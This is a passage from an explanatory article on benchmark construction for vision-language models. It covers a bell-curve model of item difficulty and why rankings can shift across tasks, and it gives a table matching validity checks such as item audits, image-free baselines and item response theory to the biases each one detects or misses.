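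The usual version also assumes that all models find the same items hard. Recht and colleagues use a similar model to illustrate why image classifiers kept almost the same order on the new ImageNet images. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation d, a classifier of skill s has an accuracy of

Φ((s − μ) / √(d² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. With d = 1 and μ = 0, classifiers of skill 1.5 and 1 score 86% and 76%. Raising μ to 1 lowers them to 64% and 50%, but their order can't change. Vision-language models do not always follow this pattern. On WorldBench, for example, Qwen3.5-VL-Plus-Thinking leads GPT-5.4 overall but trails it on documents and digital images. A single scale of difficulty can't represent that, so a stable ranking of image classifiers is no guarantee of a stable ranking of vision-language models.

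### Matching the checks to the biases

Most of the checks address either the case mix or the difficulty of the items within each kind of case, but not both.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Item audit | Ambiguous, wrongly keyed or irrelevant items | Kinds of case that are absent |
| Image-free baseline | Items that a model can answer from the text | An unusual mix of images |
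| Diversity measure | A narrow range of images | Rare things with too much weight |
| Building the set again | Dependence on who chose the items, and noise in the measure they used | Bias in the selection rule |
| Leaving one author out | One author whose items give unusual scores | Habits that all the authors share |
| Comparison with usage logs | Tasks with too much or too little weight | Difficulty within a task, and uses that people gave up on |
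| Practice survey | Common or important tasks that are missing | Difficulty within a task, and skills that examiners take for granted |
| Item response theory | Suspect answer keys, and items that do not separate strong models from weak ones | Missing items, and a set that is too hard or too easy as a whole |
| Weighted random sample | Both the wrong case mix and unusual difficulty within a kind of case | Cases outside the source, such as lesions that nobody biopsied |
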